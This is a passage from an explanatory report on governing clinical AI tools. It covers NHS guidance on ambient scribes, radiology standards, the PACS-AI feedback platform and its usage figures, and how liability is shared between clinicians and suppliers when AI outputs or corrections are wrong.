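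| Local testing | Test regularly, and more often if the tool informs clinical decisions | Assess clinical risks before use | Audit notes and monitor performance independently of the supplier |
| Vendor updates | Agree how the vendor will announce changes that may need a new check | Reassess a modified system | Cover updates in the contract and plan any new staff training |
| Learning from corrections | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

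Separate privacy rules make it harder to learn from edits. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, which Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reported on in April, tells hospitals to ensure that suppliers use patient data only for the individual's care. It doesn't cover the training of new AI products, which has different requirements. A hospital that wanted its supplier to retrain a scribe on doctors' edits would therefore need a separate legal basis. Storing a doctor's preference for bullet points would raise fewer problems because it needn't include any patient information.

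NHS England also allows hospitals to delete the recording and transcript once a clinician has signed off the note. This protects patients' privacy, but nobody can later check whether an edit corrected the scribe's mistake or added something that wasn't said aloud. Such additions were common in the notes Jeong and colleagues studied. Hospitals may keep recordings longer to monitor a tool's accuracy, and keeping a small random sample seems a reasonable compromise.

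### Radiology's own standards

Radiologists have gone further towards learning from corrections. A joint statement from five radiology societies recommends that vendors receive radiologists' changes to AI results. The statement is only advice, however, and no hospital loses its accreditation for ignoring it.

The American College of Radiology runs a voluntary recognition programme, ARCH-AI. Participating centres set up an AI oversight group, keep an inventory of their models, test them before use and monitor them afterwards. The college's Assess-AI registry collects AI results from many sites and compares them with radiologists' reports. The registry uses disagreements between the two to monitor the AI, and a radiologist's mistake does less harm there than it would in training a model.

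### PACS-AI, a platform built around feedback

*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source software that puts many of these recommendations into practice. Six Canadian sites have installed it, but only the heart institutes in Montreal and Ottawa run it on new patients as part of routine work. The other four mainly use it to analyse old scans.

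The software checks the hospital's image archive about once a minute and runs suitable models on each new scan. The results appear in a viewer that clinicians already know. Before a model's results can reach clinicians, the model must have a "model facts" label that gives its intended use, the patients it suits, its accuracy overall and by subgroup, its known failures and the date it was last revalidated.

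DeepRV, which uses heart X-ray videos to estimate whether the right side of the heart is pumping poorly, is an example of why such a label is useful. When DeepRV flags a problem, it is right only 27.7% of the time, but when it finds none, it is right 95.8% of the time. A cardiologist who knows this can use the model to rule out a problem and won't assume a false alarm means it is broken.

**Silent testing**, with the output hidden from clinicians, comes before clinical use. It shows how well the model works with the hospital's scanners and patients without putting anyone at risk from bad advice. The records from this period are also useful for later retraining because the model hasn't influenced them. However, a silent test can't show whether clinicians will notice the model's errors.

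The team also sends ten benchmark scans with each model so that a new site can confirm it gets the same results as the developers. This became necessary because different versions of a common software library processed images differently, which changed the models' predictions. A routine software update can therefore change a model's answer for the same scan, even if the model's parameters stay fixed.

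The feedback form lets a clinician agree or disagree with an output, enter a corrected label, give a reason for uncertainty, report poor image quality and record what they did next. If the clinician gives a negative rating, the form shows a fixed list of reasons. The platform logs each response with the model's version, inputs and outputs.

In the 13 weeks to 3 August 2026, Montreal's users rated 638 reports, or 14.9% of those the models returned. That is a much better response than Moscow's mammography project got, though most reports still went unrated. Of the 638 ratings, 498 were positive. The reasons for the other 140 were:

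| Reason | Ratings |
|---|---|
| Missed an important finding | 41 |
| Disputed measurement | 33 |
| Unclear or wordy text | 24 |
| Wrong images or wrong side of the body | 19 |
| Too slow | 14 |
| Other | 9 |

The list of reasons is probably the most useful part of the form. At least 38 of the 140 complaints (27%) were about wording or speed. A developer who saw only the thumbs-down ratings would count those outputs as wrong and might train the model to change correct answers.

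The 78% approval rate doesn't measure accuracy. Kadoury and colleagues warn that clinicians look more often at flagged cases and at cases where they disagree with the model. Some ratings were also for models still in silent testing.

The study does show that the platform works and that people use it. During about six weeks in June and July 2026, the Montreal models completed 515 of 607 jobs, and the other 92 failed because they had no suitable images to analyze. Over six months, the number of procedures in which clinicians consulted a result rose from about 50 to about 110 a month. In a separate evaluation of 207 patients, a model called CathEF identified clearly weakened hearts with an AUC of 0.90, measured against ultrasound.

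Kadoury and colleagues call the platform a "continuously monitored learning loop", but they don't report retraining any model on feedback or rolling one back. They say hospitals could retrain models on the outlines clinicians redraw, and that a widening gap in accuracy between groups of patients would trigger a new silent test and, if necessary, a rollback. They acknowledge that nobody has yet established whether the platform improves patients' health.

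The team's own audit shows that labels and logs need checking too. One model's label listed the wrong type of scan, and several models had missing files. None of these had reached clinical display. The team published a readiness level for every model, which is more candid than most vendors are. Only CathEF and DeepRV had completed testing on new patients.

### Can smaller hospitals keep up?

Many hospitals don't do even basic local testing. Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 American Hospital Association survey in *Health Affairs* in 2025. In the survey, 65% of US hospitals reported using predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals were more likely to test if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger system or built their own models. Hospitals reported their own testing, and a "test" could be anything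 from a brief check to a proper validation study. The figures may have improved since 2023.

A platform like PACS-AI could help with the software, but each site still has to connect it to its own archive and needs powerful graphics processors. According to 24x7, the Joint Commission's certificate is open to critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural. CHAI (2026) has published eight free "playbooks" on how to meet its recommendations. In CHAI's announcement, an IT director who supports community health centres in South Carolina praised the playbooks for recognising that such centres have limited capacity and often share services.

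A small hospital with a playbook may still lack the staff to carry out the checks, or enough patients to detect a decline in a tool's performance within a few months. Sharing a monitoring team and results with other hospitals would help with both. Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute, says health systems are ethically and legally obliged to manage the risks of AI, and wants them to do so throughout a tool's life. A hospital that can't do this for a retrained model should leave the retraining to somebody else.

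### Who answers for an error?

NHS England makes the user of an AI scribe "responsible and accountable" for the accuracy of whatever enters the record. If a doctor tells a patient to take 15 mg of a drug and the scribe writes 50 mg, the doctor is responsible for the note. A doctor who fixes a spelling mistake but misses the dose has much the same responsibility as one who changes nothing. If the scribe got the dose right and the doctor changed it to 50 mg, the error is the doctor's.

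Doctors might also face a negligence claim for rejecting sound AI advice, or be blamed for following bad advice. Mondaq's *Doctors, Bots and the Buck* quotes Medical Protection, an organisation that supports doctors facing legal claims, as warning that clinicians "could be left in a bind".

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, argue that the usual design of decision support makes this unfair. A heat sink absorbs unwanted heat from a machine, and a liability sink absorbs blame. The clinician receives a recommendation without knowing how the model reached it, and can only accept it or replace it. The model may be less accurate for some ethnic groups without the clinician knowing, and its advice can make clinicians doubt their own sound judgement. If the patient comes to harm, the clinician is still the easiest person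 to sue. (Lawton, who heads clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, lists being "a potential liability sink" as a competing interest.)

Suing the developer is harder because the patient has to prove a defect in software that even experts may struggle to interpret. The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 doesn't seem to cover software supplied without hardware. It also applies to a product as it was when supplied, so Lawton and colleagues conclude that it doesn't cover later updates or learning. On that reading, a patient harmed by something a model learned after delivery would have little chance of winning a claim under the Act.

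An NHS trust is normally liable for its employees' negligence, so a doctor is unlikely to pay damages personally. NHS England warns that the trust may have to pay if the supplier lacks cover or doesn't accept full responsibility. But the trust's liability for negligence still depends on a finding that the clinician was at fault. Lawton and colleagues add that clinicians involved in harming a patient can suffer depression or post-traumatic stress, and that many might switch the AI off.

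A doctor isn't negligent just because the AI was wrong. English courts apply the Bolam test, which Browne Jacobson's *Damned if they do, damned if they don't* describes as whether a responsible body of professionals would have acted in the same way. US malpractice law uses a broadly similar test. A doctor who sensibly followed a well-tested model should therefore have a reasonable defence. But there is little case law on AI, and nobody has settled how carefully a responsible doctor would read each draft note when there are twenty in a day.

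Fotheringham and Smith (2024), in *Accidental injustice*, agree that clinicians carry too much of the risk, and want Parliament to make developers share it. They point out that developers profit when a product succeeds but currently don't share the cost when it fails, which weakens their incentive to make it safe. Parliament has changed the usual rules before, for example by making insurers pay first when a self-driving car causes an accident. Until the law changes, Fotheringham and Smith want professional guidance on how clinicians can use AI without breaching their duty of care.

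It makes sense for clinicians and suppliers to share the risk, with each answering mainly for the errors they could reasonably have caught. Removing the clinician's responsibility altogether would be a mistake, because a doctor who was in the room knows that the dose was, say, 15 mg, while the supplier may have no way of knowing. But the supplier is much better placed to discover that a model works badly for one ethnic group.

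Lawton and colleagues also propose redesigning the tools. A diabetes model could predict the patient's blood results and heart attack risk under each treatment instead of recommending insulin, and the doctor and patient would then choose. This would give clinicians a more familiar role, but they would have no recommendation to reject, so developers would get fewer corrections and would have to rely more on outcomes.

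Fear of blame can also keep clinicians from rejecting AI outputs they doubt, as in the thyroid example from Toro-Tobon and colleagues. A hospital that wants honest feedback should make rejecting an output as easy as accepting it, and shouldn't use the feedback to discipline staff.

European law is starting to put more responsibility on developers. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they will have to consider how any ability to keep learning after release affects it.

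A later version of the model could also learn a clinician's mistaken correction and harm a patient at another hospital. The clinician probably wouldn't be liable, because they had no part in that patient's care and no control over the training. Responsibility would more naturally fall on whoever chose to train on the correction without checking it, which could be the vendor or a hospital. NHS England already advises hospitals to settle in their contracts how customising a scribe affects liability, even if they only write their own templates. A contract that allows retraining on corrections should also cover how that retraining affects liability.
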